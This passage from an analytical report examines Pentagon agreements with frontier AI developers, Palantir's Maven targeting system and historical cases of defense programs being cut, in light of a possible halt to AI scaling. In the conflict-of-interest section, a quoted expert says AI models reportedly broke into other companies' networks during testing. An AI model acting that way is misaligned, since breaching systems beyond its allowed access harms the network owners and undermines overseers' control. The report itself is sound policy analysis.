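In return, the developers brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform, on current and likely future uses, and on where they expect the technology to go. They also comment on the department's strategy for adopting frontier AI. Google agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises that participants talk through.

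The companies were also to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict what could go wrong with future models and how someone might misuse them. The Pentagon hoped these exchanges would allow "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

The Pentagon added items to its purchase list in later versions of the contracts, but it redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and the companies' confidential information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what work was added. The 2026 amendments moved some of the companies' tools onto classified networks and led to the break with Anthropic.

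### Suppliers as advisers on future demand

Some of these provisions would be normal in any technology contract. A company that sells complicated software to an army will train the users and explain how well the software performs. Tabletop exercises also have an innocent purpose, since officials who have never worked with a model learn from people who have.

The clauses on strategy go further. When an official is deciding how much AI the department should plan to buy in three years, the agreements let a developer see the department's plans, tell the official what its models will be able to do by then, and comment on whether the plans are ambitious enough. The stated purpose of those comments is to make sure that AI can be "delivered and scaled to meet the warfighter's needs". Under its agreement, Google is to "inform" the strategy of the Pentagon and the CDAO, and it is also one of a handful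 of firms able to sell what that strategy calls for.

Ordinary procurement rules restrict contractors from supplying a product whose specifications they wrote. Those rules do not automatically apply to other transaction agreements, and they might not cover general advice about strategy anyway. So the main check on this kind of influence is the judgment of the officials receiving the advice.

The clauses are also written on the assumption that models will keep improving. The companies are to project "future trends in frontier AI maturation", and the contracts describe them as having "a clear vision of the next wave" of developments. An official who plans around those projections gains a reason to want scaling to continue. If a government later considered a halt and asked the Pentagon what would be lost, the answer could rely partly on estimates the developers had supplied.

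It is unclear how much of this happened. The papers describe what the companies agreed to do, and The Intercept's account contains no example of a briefing that changed a plan or a budget. There is no public evidence that a company suggested Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models, though developers would certainly welcome it. The clauses are best read as giving the four developers regular access to the people who plan demand, at a time when each had received about $2 million under the agreements.

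### Is the exchange a conflict of interest?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies should not report the risks of their own products, especially when lives are at stake. She called the practice a "subversion of democratic processes" and wants independent assessors to do the work. In her view, the developers' risk forecasts have offered little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. She also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing, which undermines their credibility as advisers on safeguards.

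Khlaaf's point about self-interest is strongest for the arms race, because a company that forecasts China is about to catch up gives the government a reason to buy more and would profit if it did. Her point is weaker for warnings that a coming model could be dangerous. Such warnings can make a product sound powerful, as she suspects, but they also give officials a reason to slow down, so a supplier that only wanted sales would have some reason to keep quiet.

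The Pentagon justifies the exchange by saying that the developers know things it cannot find out elsewhere. They see their next models months before anyone else does, and the contracts refer to the need to "avoid strategic surprise". CDAO added that the partnerships would help the companies understand what national security requires. Both claims are reasonable, since an army that learned about a new hacking ability only on the day of its public release would be worse prepared, and a developer that knew nothing about military work could hardly judge where its model would fail.

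The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the government can check what it is told. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the CDAO's predecessor, says in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that confidence in a model comes from the company sharing its internal tests and from the government being able to run its own. On that view, sharing test results is welcome, provided someone in the Pentagon can repeat the tests. Advice on how much to buy is harder to check because no test can settle it.

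Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had recently cut its office for operational testing in half, and that proper evaluations take far longer than these awards took to come together. The CDAO would not say how it had vetted the four models, but promised to assess risks during the prototype work. Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, since the government could do much more testing with them than with ordinary access. Anthropic replied that it does not share its weights, and the other three companies did not respond.

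## What do the partnerships with defense contractors add?

The 2025 awards gave four developers regular contact with the Pentagon's planners. But an officer planning a strike can do little with a model until someone has put it on a secure network and connected it to the officer's maps, sensors and databases. Developers have largely left that work to experienced firms. Meta and Anthropic relied on government contractors to handle the security and procurement requirements, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reports that firms that already understood government contracting had a head start when Washington wanted to adopt AI quickly and widely.

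### How a model reaches a military user

Usually three companies share the work. The developer supplies the model, and a cloud company runs it on computers that the government has approved for classified data. The integrator connects it to the customer's data and builds the interface staff use to ask it questions and act on the answers.

Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced a partnership of this kind on 7 November 2024. Anthropic supplied its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and Amazon supplied the cloud. Palantir contributed its AI Platform (AIP), which links a language model to a customer's data, and hosted the models in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6. Few companies hold that accreditation, which covers data classified up to "secret", one level below top secret, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*. Anthropic could therefore reach users on secret networks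 without first getting accredited itself.

The companies said the purpose was to process large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and help officials make decisions in "time-sensitive situations", while leaving the authority to decide with the officials. They did not mention weapons, but a time-sensitive situation in a military headquarters can easily be a strike.

### Drones, documents and war plans

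OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership on 4 December 2024, eleven months after OpenAI loosened its usage policy. They planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats to help "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Anduril (2024) said the work would combine the models with its own hardware and its Lattice software platform to protect US and allied personnel.

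OpenAI's partnership with Anduril was the narrowest of the partnerships and the most directly connected to weapons. In October 2025 the Army chose Anduril as the winner of a competition for counter-drone fire control, the software that directs weapons onto a target (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). It is unclear whether OpenAI's models contributed to the winning system.

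Meta's partners needed less from the developer, because anyone Meta exempts from its military ban can download Llama and run it on their own machines. Lockheed Martin (2024) put Llama into its AI Factory, an in-house system for building AI tools, to write code, analyze data and improve business processes. Scale AI fine-tuned Llama 3 (trained it further on specialized material) for planning military operations and called the result Defense Llama. Meta does not charge for Llama, but it was an investor in Scale AI (Fortune, 2024), so it could still gain if Scale's defense business grew.

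The integrators partnered with more than one AI developer. Palantir was on Clegg's list of Meta partners on 4 November and announced its deal with Anthropic three days later. Anduril was on the same list a month before it announced its partnership with OpenAI.

### Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the clearest example of what an integrator does. It came out of Project Maven, which Palantir joined soon after Google's staff protested and the company withdrew in 2018. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines many sources of intelligence. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed 179 sources into its version in 2024.

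Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target in live drone or satellite video. A user selects one and compares the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects, all in the same program.

Palantir's Maven contracts have grown quickly. In May 2024 the Army, acting for the Pentagon, gave Palantir a five-year contract with a ceiling of $480 million. That September Palantir received a separate five-year contract worth $99.8 million to extend access to every military service, according to GovCon Wire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024). In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the first contract's ceiling by $795 million, to $1.275 billion. An Army official said the increase was to prepare for future demand and that "no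 acquisition decisions have been made", according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025).

The higher ceiling, like OpenAI's $200 million, was therefore not a purchase. But HigherGov's *W911QX24D0012*, the database's record of the Palantir contract, shows about $293 million obligated by September 2025. That is 23 percent of the ceiling and nearly 150 times what the Pentagon committed to each developer at signing.

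The contract also followed a route that the developers' prototypes could take. Palantir built a prototype under an other transaction agreement, and the Army then invited it alone to bid for production. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September and to move its contracts into an existing Army Enterprise Agreement, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The 2024 contract is therefore no longer a good guide to the program's size.

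### Who uses Maven

The best public count of Maven's users comes from Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran part of the program. He said in May 2025 that Maven had more than 20,000 active users, more than double the number in January. CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later, but that estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

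Palantir's figures deserve some caution. In 2024 Shyam Sankar, its chief technology officer, asked the House Armed Services Committee for more funding for Maven and said it had "tens of thousands" of users, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Whitworth's numbers imply only about 10,000 active users in January 2025. Sankar may have been counting everyone with an account.

Military use of Maven is growing. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and NATO's version became fully operational that June (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). The Army is adding Maven to its schools. It held a week of lessons for instructors in February 2026 and is developing a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to its own article, *Army's Combined Arms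 Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*.

Many of these users seem to want Maven. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that it was growing "because people like it", and a Northern Command spokesperson called its new budget status a positive step. Giving it up would also be hard. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), which a commander who lost it would have to revive or do without.

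### What the language models do in it

Palantir's commercial customers can choose among many language models in AIP, but few were available on classified networks. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models there, and CSIS reports that Claude did all of Maven's language-model work until the Pentagon broke with the company in 2026. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that by October the department had replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and with downloadable models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

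One Maven tool answers questions about documents that a user uploads. Another lets users set up assistants that can draw on the organization's own data. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA, said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action and find patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections. A language model also helps staff search the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies.

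According to press reports, US forces used Claude in 2026 through Maven in the war in Iran and through an unspecified Palantir system in the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran, ten times what they could have managed without it. How much Claude contributed to that is unknown. The Wall Street Journal described its role as "target identification", which could mean that it summarized reports about a site or that it helped identify the site as a target.

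Palantir has used the war to advertise its product. Sankar called Iran the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by technology and AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). He later told CBS that one person with AI could plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, work that had once taken 50 people two weeks, though he denied that AI picks the targets. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war, although people who watched the Pentagon's video demonstration of Maven, in effect an "extended Palantir commercial", had concluded that it was.

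The best evidence on productivity predates Claude's arrival. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Palantir made Claude available in AIP only in November 2024, so the corps got that result from the shared map, the computer vision and the redesigned work. An unnamed NGA official, whom CSIS quotes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. If that is roughly right, language models add a great deal to a system that was already valuable without them.

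### Does the integrator need better models?

Palantir has a much stronger constituency than the developers do. It has a production contract, tens of thousands of military users who know its software, and commanders who would object if Maven disappeared. Its revenue from defense contracts has grown by an average of 50 percent a year over the past decade, according to a Brennan Center analysis that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites. Sankar has lobbied Congress for Maven by name and was sworn into the Army's Executive Innovation Corps, a unit for technology executives.

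Margaret Mullins argues in *From Customer to Hostage* (2026) that the US government has become "cripplingly reliant" on commercial vendors for its technology. She is writing about government in general, but the description fits Maven, where the vendor is Palantir, whichever company's model the system uses.

A halt in training more capable models would barely touch most of this business. According to budget documents in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), the program that funds Maven pays for:

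- user licenses
- engineers who connect new data sources
- outside vendors who build applications on Maven
- cloud computing

All of that work could go on for years with the models available in December 2026, because there are still military commands to train and databases to connect.

Sankar has played down the importance of any particular model. In an April 2025 interview, he argued that general-purpose models had become a commodity and that the value now lay in tools for using them safely at scale, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar on enterprise AI autonomy* (2025). He said that downloadable models had caught up with closed ones on benchmarks and that the cost of running models had fallen sharply. He had an obvious motive for this argument, since it implies that what Palantir supplies is scarcer than the models. But Palantir did work with several developers at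 once, and it later replaced Claude.

Economists would call models and integration complements because people use them together, like printers and ink. A firm that sells one gains when the other gets cheaper. Palantir would therefore do best if several developers with similar models competed on price. The Maven contract has a fixed price, so if that price includes the models, Palantir keeps the savings when they get cheaper. The Pentagon budgets for cloud computing separately, so some of the savings would go to the government.

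A halt that only capped the size of training runs would not end this competition. Developers could still undercut one another, and cheaper chips could still lower the cost of running existing models. A stricter halt that also restricted research, as MIRI proposes, might slow the fall in prices.

Scaling is also a risk for integrators, and a halt would protect Palantir from it. Much of what Palantir sells is engineering, such as cleaning up data, linking systems and turning procedures into software. CSIS notes that many technology companies now use AI agents to do most of their software development, and Palantir's own Maven Logic tool lets users build functions without writing code. If coding agents became good enough for a headquarters to connect its own databases, the Pentagon would need fewer of Palantir's engineers. OpenAI and Google, which now have their own agreements for classified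 networks, could offer to supply the whole system.

Palantir still has two good reasons to want scaling. First, language models gave it a new product line. Chief executive Alex Karp told CNBC in June 2026 that Maven takes language models and makes them "actually lethal and useful on the battlefield", according to *Alex Karp* (2026), a summary of the interview. Palantir presumably hopes that better models will have more uses it can charge for. Second, Hegseth's rule that new models must reach users within 30 days of release creates work for whoever installs them. Palantir would lose some of this future growth in a halt, but it would keep its existing customers and much of the work they pay for.

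Among the other integrators, Lockheed Martin would lose little, because it makes most of its money from aircraft and missiles. Anduril sells hardware, and its drone defense probably depends more on its own sensors and data than on the size of OpenAI's next model. Scale AI would lose the most, because developers buy its data to train new models and would need less of it.

Palantir's place at the Pentagon is not guaranteed either. When the department appointed an Army colonel to direct the Maven program in August 2026, an official said it was still evaluating "programmatic options" to get the best value for taxpayers, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). So Palantir will probably put its political effort into keeping Maven before it puts any into protecting the developers' freedom to train larger models.

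Palantir's executives may still fight a halt out of conviction, even if the company could withstand one commercially. On CBS in October 2026, Sankar blamed much of the fear of AI on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and called it a "millenarian doomsday cult". According to Stan, he called a researcher's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI ends humanity theology, not science. He would be unlikely to support a halt meant to prevent that outcome.

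## How did earlier military technologies gain constituencies, and were they ever stopped?

President Dwight Eisenhower would have recognised Palantir's hold on Maven, with its production contract, loyal users and lobbying in Congress. In his farewell address of 17 January 1961, he said that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War but now had a permanent one "of vast proportions". He added that three and a half million people worked directly in the defense establishment, and that the country spent more on military security each year than the net income of all its corporations (National Archives, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*).

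Eisenhower thought the arms industry was necessary, but he worried about its effect on government. He warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", which allows that the influence could grow without anyone plotting it. The speech also contains a less famous warning about research, which had become so expensive that the federal government was paying for more and more of it. He feared that federal money would come to dominate scholars, and that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". This second warning applies more closely than the first to developers who brief the Pentagon on the AI it will need.

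Eisenhower did not explain how the influence worked, but Gordon Adams and James Kurth later did, in enough detail that their explanations can be compared with what Congress and the Pentagon decided.

### The iron triangle and the follow-on imperative

In 1981 Gordon Adams, a defense analyst at the Council on Economic Priorities, described an "iron triangle" of the Pentagon bureaucracy, Congress and the contractors. Officials want budgets, companies want orders, and members of Congress want jobs for their voters and money for their campaigns, so each can help the other two. Adams studied seven large contractors, including Boeing, General Dynamics and Rockwell International. He thought the participants worked hard to keep outsiders away from their decisions and came to believe they were serving the public.

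The triangle explains why programs are hard to cut, but it makes the participants look more united than they are. Salisbury (2024), in *Beyond the Iron Triangle*, objects that each corner contains people with different aims, that the model leaves out universities, and that it can't explain change over time. *The Many Lines of Defense*, an article on the politics of US weapons buying, also rejects the idea of a unified complex and instead describes a shifting balance among companies, armed services and legislators. In the 1990s, for example, Army officials pointed out that they could equip a whole division for what the Air Force wanted to spend on its new fighter.

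James Kurth, a political scientist at Swarthmore College, argued that as a large aerospace production line's contract runs out, the Pentagon gives it a new one, usually for a similar product. He called this the "follow-on imperative". Lockheed, for instance, built the Polaris, Poseidon and Trident submarine-launched missiles in succession. The Pentagon wants to keep a skilled workforce it may need later, legislators want to avoid layoffs, and the company already knows how to build the next version. Kurth also described a "bail-out imperative", under which the government steers work to a contractor in financial trouble.

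Kurth tested these ideas on the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. They explained many of the decisions, but strategic and bureaucratic motives better explained the choice to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile. Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, concluded that no single theory was enough to explain the decisions.

Adams's theory predicts that the people around a cancelled program will fight to keep it, whereas Kurth's predicts that many of them will settle for another contract, because they care more about continuing to have work than about which weapon it is for.

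### Do military jobs in a district change votes?

Members of Congress clearly defend weapons built in their districts. *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives* (Ray 1981) gives the example of Robert Leggett, a California Democrat. He was one of the Armed Services Committee members most eager to cut military spending, but he lobbied hard for a naval shipyard and an air base in his area. He explained that he would not end a submarine contract that employed 8,000 people in his district. Ray then asked whether such jobs would also make a member vote for military spending in general.

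Researchers usually look for a link between the military money or jobs in a state or district and how its members of Congress vote on defense. Ray's review of the earlier studies found only weak evidence of one. Senators from states with a disproportionate share of military business were slightly more likely to be hawks, but party and ideology may have mattered more. Studies of the House found little support for a link.

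Later work mostly agreed that ideology was the main influence. *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* (2008), an analysis of key Senate votes from 1947 to 2000, challenges that consensus. It argues that researchers had defined economic interest too narrowly by counting only income from supplying the armed forces. Voters may also have an economic stake in the wider goals of national security policy.

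Rebecca Thorpe, a political scientist at the University of Washington, found another weakness in most earlier studies, which treated a defense plant as equally important wherever it stood. A plant that is one employer among many in a large city may support most of the local economy in a small town. For *The American Warfare State* (2014), Thorpe mapped the main defense companies and traced contracts down to the subcontractors, then looked at how the number of defense facilities in a district combined with how sparsely populated it was.

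Thorpe compared these figures with members' positions on more than 30 House votes from 1993 to 1997, listed in *Appendix 5.2. House Roll-Call Votes*. The votes included proposals to cut the whole defense budget, stop particular weapons and limit arms sales. She told UW Today in *Rebecca Thorpe studies military spending in new book The American Warfare State* (2014) that the most consistent supporters of military spending came disproportionately from districts that relied heavily on it.

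Party still made a large difference. On Thorpe's scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete support for defense spending, Democrats averaged 0.41 and Republicans 0.88 (*Appendix 5.1. Descriptive statistics*). The gap of 0.47 is larger than the standard deviation for the whole House, 0.34.

The effects of party and local defense money are hard to separate, though. In the 1950s Democrats in Congress supported military spending more than Republicans did. The parties had switched by the 1980s, after defense work had moved towards the South and West and the South had become more Republican, as Thorpe (2016) explains in *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*. If the money helped shape the parties' positions, a study that controls for party will understate the money's effect. The influence could also run the other way, with hawkish members winning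 more contracts for their districts.

Matchett (2023), in *The domestic politics of defense in the U.S. Congress*, offers a way to reconcile these results by separating members' work on defense from their votes. Members with military industry in their districts did more work on defense issues, but the industry did not explain how members voted. Many members who had little interest in defense still voted for defense bills. Drawing on survey experiments and 80 years of congressional behaviour, Matchett argues that they feared being called "soft on defense", especially when the country felt threatened.

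The studies suggest that local military business has a small effect on how the typical member votes and a larger effect on which members write the bills. That is enough to protect many programs. Every amendment on Thorpe's list that would have cut a particular weapon failed. In 1996 the House voted 307 to 119 against slowing development of the F-22 fighter. Thorpe writes that Congress ended no weapons production lines after the Soviet collapse, although defense secretaries and presidents testified that many were no longer necessary.

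Presidents had more success. In 1997 the House voted 216 to 209 to keep $331 million toward B-2 stealth bombers beyond the 21 it had already authorized. The Clinton administration did not want any more, and the fleet stayed at 21.

### The B-1 bomber

The Air Force wanted 244 B-1s to replace the B-52 as its main long-range bomber. By 1977 the price had passed $100 million each. Rockwell, the builder, had spread subcontracts over 48 states. Adams wrote a study of the plane's cost and constituency before he developed the idea of the iron triangle.

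On 30 June 1977 President Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber. He chose instead to put long-range cruise missiles on existing B-52s, which could launch them without flying over Soviet air defenses. Congress agreed after close votes. The bomber's constituency had formally lost, even though it had everything the iron triangle is supposed to provide.

But Carter stopped only production and let the Air Force keep flying the prototypes. The flights kept engineers employed, produced data and gave supporters an existing plane they could cite, so Rockwell and its allies in the Air Force did not have to start again when politics changed. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the next year Congress told the Pentagon to develop a new bomber by 1987. Ronald Reagan, who had attacked the cancellation in his campaign, announced on 2 October 1981 that the government would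 buy 100 of a modified version, the B-1B. The Air Force received the first in 1985 and the last in 1988.

How much credit Rockwell and the Air Force deserve for the revival is hard to judge. Reagan was increasing almost all military spending, and a president who wanted a bomber quickly had few other choices, because the stealth bomber was still years away. The constituency probably could not have revived the B-1 under Carter, but it could keep the plane the quickest option until a more sympathetic president arrived.

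Rockwell also got little in exchange for the cancellation. The cruise missile work went mainly to Boeing, which had also built the B-52. Rockwell was building the Space Shuttle for NASA, but its bomber team had no other bomber to work on.

### The F-22 fighter

The F-22 is the best-documented case of a constituency fighting for a program and losing, and Salisbury describes it in detail. The plane was designed to replace the F-15 and defeat the next generation of Soviet fighters. Lockheed and its partners won the contract in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

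The original plan was to buy 750 planes for $25 billion, about $33 million each. By 1999 it was 339 planes for more than $62 billion, about $183 million each. Lockheed had bid low to win the contract, expecting to raise the price later, and the Air Force kept adding requirements.

That year two senior members of the House, Republican Jerry Lewis and Democrat Jack Murtha, tried to withhold money to force the Air Force to confront the cost of the F-22. Lockheed sent a former senator and two former representatives to lobby their old colleagues. One member recalled discussing the plane with a former colleague in the House sauna. The Air Force, which is barred from lobbying Congress, formed a "Raptor Recovery Team" and described its work as providing information. The program survived, but with less money than President Clinton had requested.

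The attacks of 11 September 2001 then removed most of the pressure, although the plane had little to do with fighting terrorists. A Boeing vice president predicted that any member who voted against defense funds "will be looking for a new job after next November". This is Matchett's "soft on defense" mechanism, and the vice president stood to gain from it.

In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that F-22 production would end at 187 planes. By then Lockheed had suppliers in 44 states. The company and its partners persuaded 44 senators, 200 representatives and 12 governors to sign letters supporting the plane. The members of Congress claimed that it sustained 95,000 jobs.

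Gates called in Lockheed's chief executive and told him, "If you oppose me on this, I'll eat your lunch." He could make that threat because the Pentagon was Lockheed's most important customer and was about to buy far more of its F-35s. The F-22 program would lose 11,000 jobs by 2011, while the F-35 program would add 44,000. Lockheed announced that it would stop lobbying.

Members of Congress kept pushing for more F-22s without Lockheed. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 13 to 11 to buy seven more planes, and its House counterpart voted 31 to 30 to spend $369 million on parts for future ones. Some supporters had weak local ties to the plane. Rob Bishop of Utah wanted F-22s at his local air base. Senator Daniel Inouye said Hawaii had no F-22 jobs, but Lockheed had other facilities there and had contributed more than $50,000 to his campaigns over two years.

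Advocates also defended jobs on national security grounds. In *Maintaining the Superiority of America's Defense Industrial Base*, the Heritage Foundation argued that skilled workers are hard to recruit back once they leave an industry, and urged Congress to look closely at the closure of the F-22 line and several others. *Politics and Defense Capabilities* (2014) lists the industrial base as one of three reasons that politicians repeatedly give for changing military programs, along with future markets and a "national security imperative". Concerns about the industrial base can be real, but supporters of any program can raise them, however weak the case for the weapon itself.

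President Obama threatened to veto the whole defense bill, and Gates, Vice President Joe Biden and the White House chief of staff lobbied senators. On 21 July 2009 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove the money for the extra planes. Senator John Kerry, who had supported the planes in committee, changed sides.

F-22 production has not resumed. At Congress's request, the Air Force estimated in 2017 that 194 more planes would cost about $50 billion, and it decided against buying them. Reopening the line had become more expensive each year as workers moved on and suppliers stopped making the parts. The B-1's supporters had waited only four years for that program's revival, and test aircraft kept flying for most of that time.

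### Nuclear test explosions

The nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia had a more fundamental interest at stake. For decades they had designed warheads and exploded them, in later years under the Nevada desert, to learn whether the designs worked. These tests were central to weapons designers' careers and to their standing within the laboratories.

The United States held its last nuclear test before the moratorium on 23 September 1992. Days later President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a spending law in which Congress had included a nine-month pause in testing and strict limits on later tests. The law also banned US tests after September 1996 unless another country conducted one. Bill Clinton extended the pause in 1993 and decided in 1995 to seek a treaty that would ban all nuclear explosions, however small.

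The laboratories accepted this in exchange for a large new program, which became known as stockpile stewardship. Their scientists would maintain the existing warheads without exploding them by taking weapons apart to inspect them, experimenting on the materials and simulating explosions on some of the fastest computers in the world. Clinton promised about $4.5 billion a year for ten years. Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that compresses small amounts of fuel until they fuse, and Sandia got the first computer to perform a trillion calculations a second.

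Clinton also included the laboratories' concerns in the terms, promising to keep the ability to resume testing and to consider withdrawing from the treaty if officials could no longer certify a critical type of warhead without test explosions. The laboratory directors would advise on that certification, so they kept a say in whether the ban should continue.

Despite the bargain, the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour, 51 against and one senator voting present. Ratification needed two-thirds. The directors had told senators that they were confident in the current stockpile but could not guarantee that stewardship would fully replace testing, and opponents used that testimony against the treaty. The pause in testing survived the defeat, but it depended on each president's policy after the legal ban lapsed in 1998, when India and Pakistan tested weapons.

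The laboratories gave up nuclear testing but kept their institutions, and the test ban did not require the United States to dismantle any warheads. A full nuclear disarmament treaty would have threatened them much more, and probably no stewardship program could have won their consent to it.

### Microchips

At the end of the 1950s, Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor developed the first integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. The early chips were too expensive for most civilian uses. In 1962 the average chip cost about $50, and US military and space programs bought the entire output. The most important early uses were the guidance systems of the Air Force's Minuteman II missile and NASA's Apollo spacecraft.

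These orders let manufacturers learn to make chips in quantity. By 1968 the average price had fallen to a little over $2. Computer makers started buying them in large numbers, and the government's share of sales by value fell to 72 percent in 1965 and 37 percent in 1968. Military demand kept growing for part of this time, but civilian demand grew much faster.

The chip companies stopped depending on the Pentagon because they found better customers, so nobody had to defeat a constituency. The Pentagon also lost much of its power to decide what they made. By 1980 military electronics had fallen so far behind commercial chips that the Pentagon started a special program to catch up.

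In 1987, when Japanese companies were taking much of the memory chip market, US manufacturers turned back to the government for help, arguing that the armed forces would become dependent on foreign suppliers. Congress agreed to put about $100 million a year, through DARPA, into Sematech, a research consortium of 14 companies. By then, Pentagon orders were a small part of those companies' business. A company can therefore win support with a national security argument even if it earns little from defense work, provided officials believe that the country needs its product.

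### When does a constituency lose?

A president or defense secretary had a much better chance of stopping a weapons program than a member of Congress who proposed an amendment, but it still took a great deal of effort. Gates told Obama that he would achieve nothing else on the defense budget if he lost the F-22 vote, and the administration had to threaten a veto over a few planes.

A program was also easier to stop when its main contractor had other business to protect. Lockheed gave up the F-22 because it had the F-35. This fits Kurth's theory better than Adams's. Gates openly defended his decision by saying he had taken care of the industrial base. The nuclear laboratories received replacement work that matched their skills. Rockwell's bomber team received nothing comparable and had good reason to wait for the next president.

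Rival interests also helped stop programs. The F-35 had a main engine from Pratt & Whitney and an alternative that General Electric was developing near the Ohio district of John Boehner, the Speaker of the House. In February 2011 the House voted 233 to 198 to end the alternative, according to KUNC's *Whether GOP Or Democrats, Lawmakers Find Home Turf Cuts Tough* (2011). Boehner's local interest was not enough to save it when Pratt & Whitney would gain from the cut.

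Contractors and the armed services know this, and sometimes avoid creating a loser. In 2004 the Navy picked two teams, led by Lockheed and General Dynamics, to build prototypes of a new coastal warship instead of choosing between them. Salisbury cites anonymous Pentagon sources who acknowledged that this widened industry support for the ship. When a House committee threatened to remove the funding, Lockheed advertised in the metro stations near Capitol Hill and the Pentagon, and Congress provided more money than the Navy had requested.

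A rise in the perceived foreign threat could rescue a troubled program, as it did for the B-1 after 1979 and the F-22 after 2001. Whether the weapon suited the new threat did not matter much.

None of these decisions ended the underlying military capability. Carter replaced the bomber with missiles, Gates replaced one fighter with another, and the laboratories replaced explosions with simulation. At least one weapons program was clearly stopped more completely. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the US stockpile destroyed, and two years later he turned part of the main research centre, Fort Detrick, over to cancer research. Nixon's advisers doubted the weapons were much use to a country with nuclear weapons, so the armed forces had less reason to fight for them than for a bomber.

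### Which case is closest to frontier AI?

Microchips are the closest match to frontier AI. Like the chip companies after the late 1960s, frontier AI developers earn most of their money from civilian customers, and the Pentagon cannot easily direct what they build. They can still argue, as the chip companies did in 1987, that the country's security depends on their success. The roughly $2 million that the Pentagon obligated to each developer in 2025 is weak evidence of how well that argument will work.

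Military orders made the early chip industry possible, while AI developers built a civilian business first and then went to the Pentagon. The chip industry's history is a weak guide to how AI developers would behave under pressure, because no government tried to stop chips from improving.

The F-22 is the best example of how a contractor lobbies, but Gates's threat worked only because Lockheed depended on the Pentagon. A defense secretary would have far less power over Google, which could lose every military contract with little effect on its business. AI developers, however, lack the factory jobs in dozens of states that kept senators fighting for the F-22 after Lockheed had given up. This comparison doesn't settle whether AI is gaining the kind of permanent budget line that sustained the F-22.

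The B-1 shows how a partial cancellation can leave a program ready to return. An AI developer that stopped training larger models would similarly still have its researchers, data and computers at first. But it might lose its staff and investors over four years, while a bomber design would still be useful after four years without production.

The test ban is the nearest precedent for a halt to scaling, because it stopped a way of improving weapons while leaving the existing ones in service. The government could buy the laboratories' agreement because it already paid for almost all their work. It would need far more money to buy the agreement of companies whose investors expect each model to be better than the last. Seismic stations could also detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, whereas no instrument can detect a training run at that distance.

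## Has military AI become a permanent part of the budget?

By early December 2026, most of the large sums for military AI were either contract ceilings or a request for one-time money that Congress had not granted. Palantir's Maven was the main exception. Senate appropriators were also trying to move a small part of the Pentagon's drone request into the regular budget.

### What the contract totals count

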